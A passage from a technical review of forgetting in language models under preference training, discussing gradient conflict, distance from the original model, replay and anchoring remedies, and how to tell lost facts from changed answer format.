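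If later training makes a model forget a preference by directly opposing it, the gradients of the two objectives should point in opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues found them almost at right angles, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. For gradients of equal size, a cosine of −0.007 means that a small step harms the earlier objective less than 1% as fast as a step directly against it would. Direct opposition is therefore unlikely to have caused the large losses. But the team measured gradients only a few times per run and only for the added LoRA weights, so there could be conflicts at other times or in other weights.

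These experiments measured preferences rather than facts, but they give a reason to expect that preference training could affect some facts much more than others, and that confidence before training won't always protect them.

### Which explanations the remedies support

Distance from the original model has the broadest support as a cause of forgetting, because limiting weight changes preserved abilities in very different kinds of training. But it may not be a separate cause from the lack of old data in training. Replay and joint training could work by keeping the model's outputs on old material close to the original model's, even if the weights change a lot. Measuring output changes on old and new prompts in the same runs would help show whether they do.

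Whether the source of the responses explains the benefit remains largely untested. BAPO's anchor and Shen and colleagues' replay both use the model's own text, but neither experiment replaced that text with correct responses from another model. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from covering the old material rather than from the model's own wording.

The remedies also don't show whether a model has lost facts or only changed its answer format. Averaging and anchoring both make a model write more like it did earlier in training, so they could raise an exact-match score by bringing back short answers without restoring any facts. To rule this out, researchers could add each remedy to the same DPO run and grade the answers to PopQA and TriviaQA questions by meaning. Repeating Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO run without its general preference pairs would be a simple way to start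 isolating the effect of replay.
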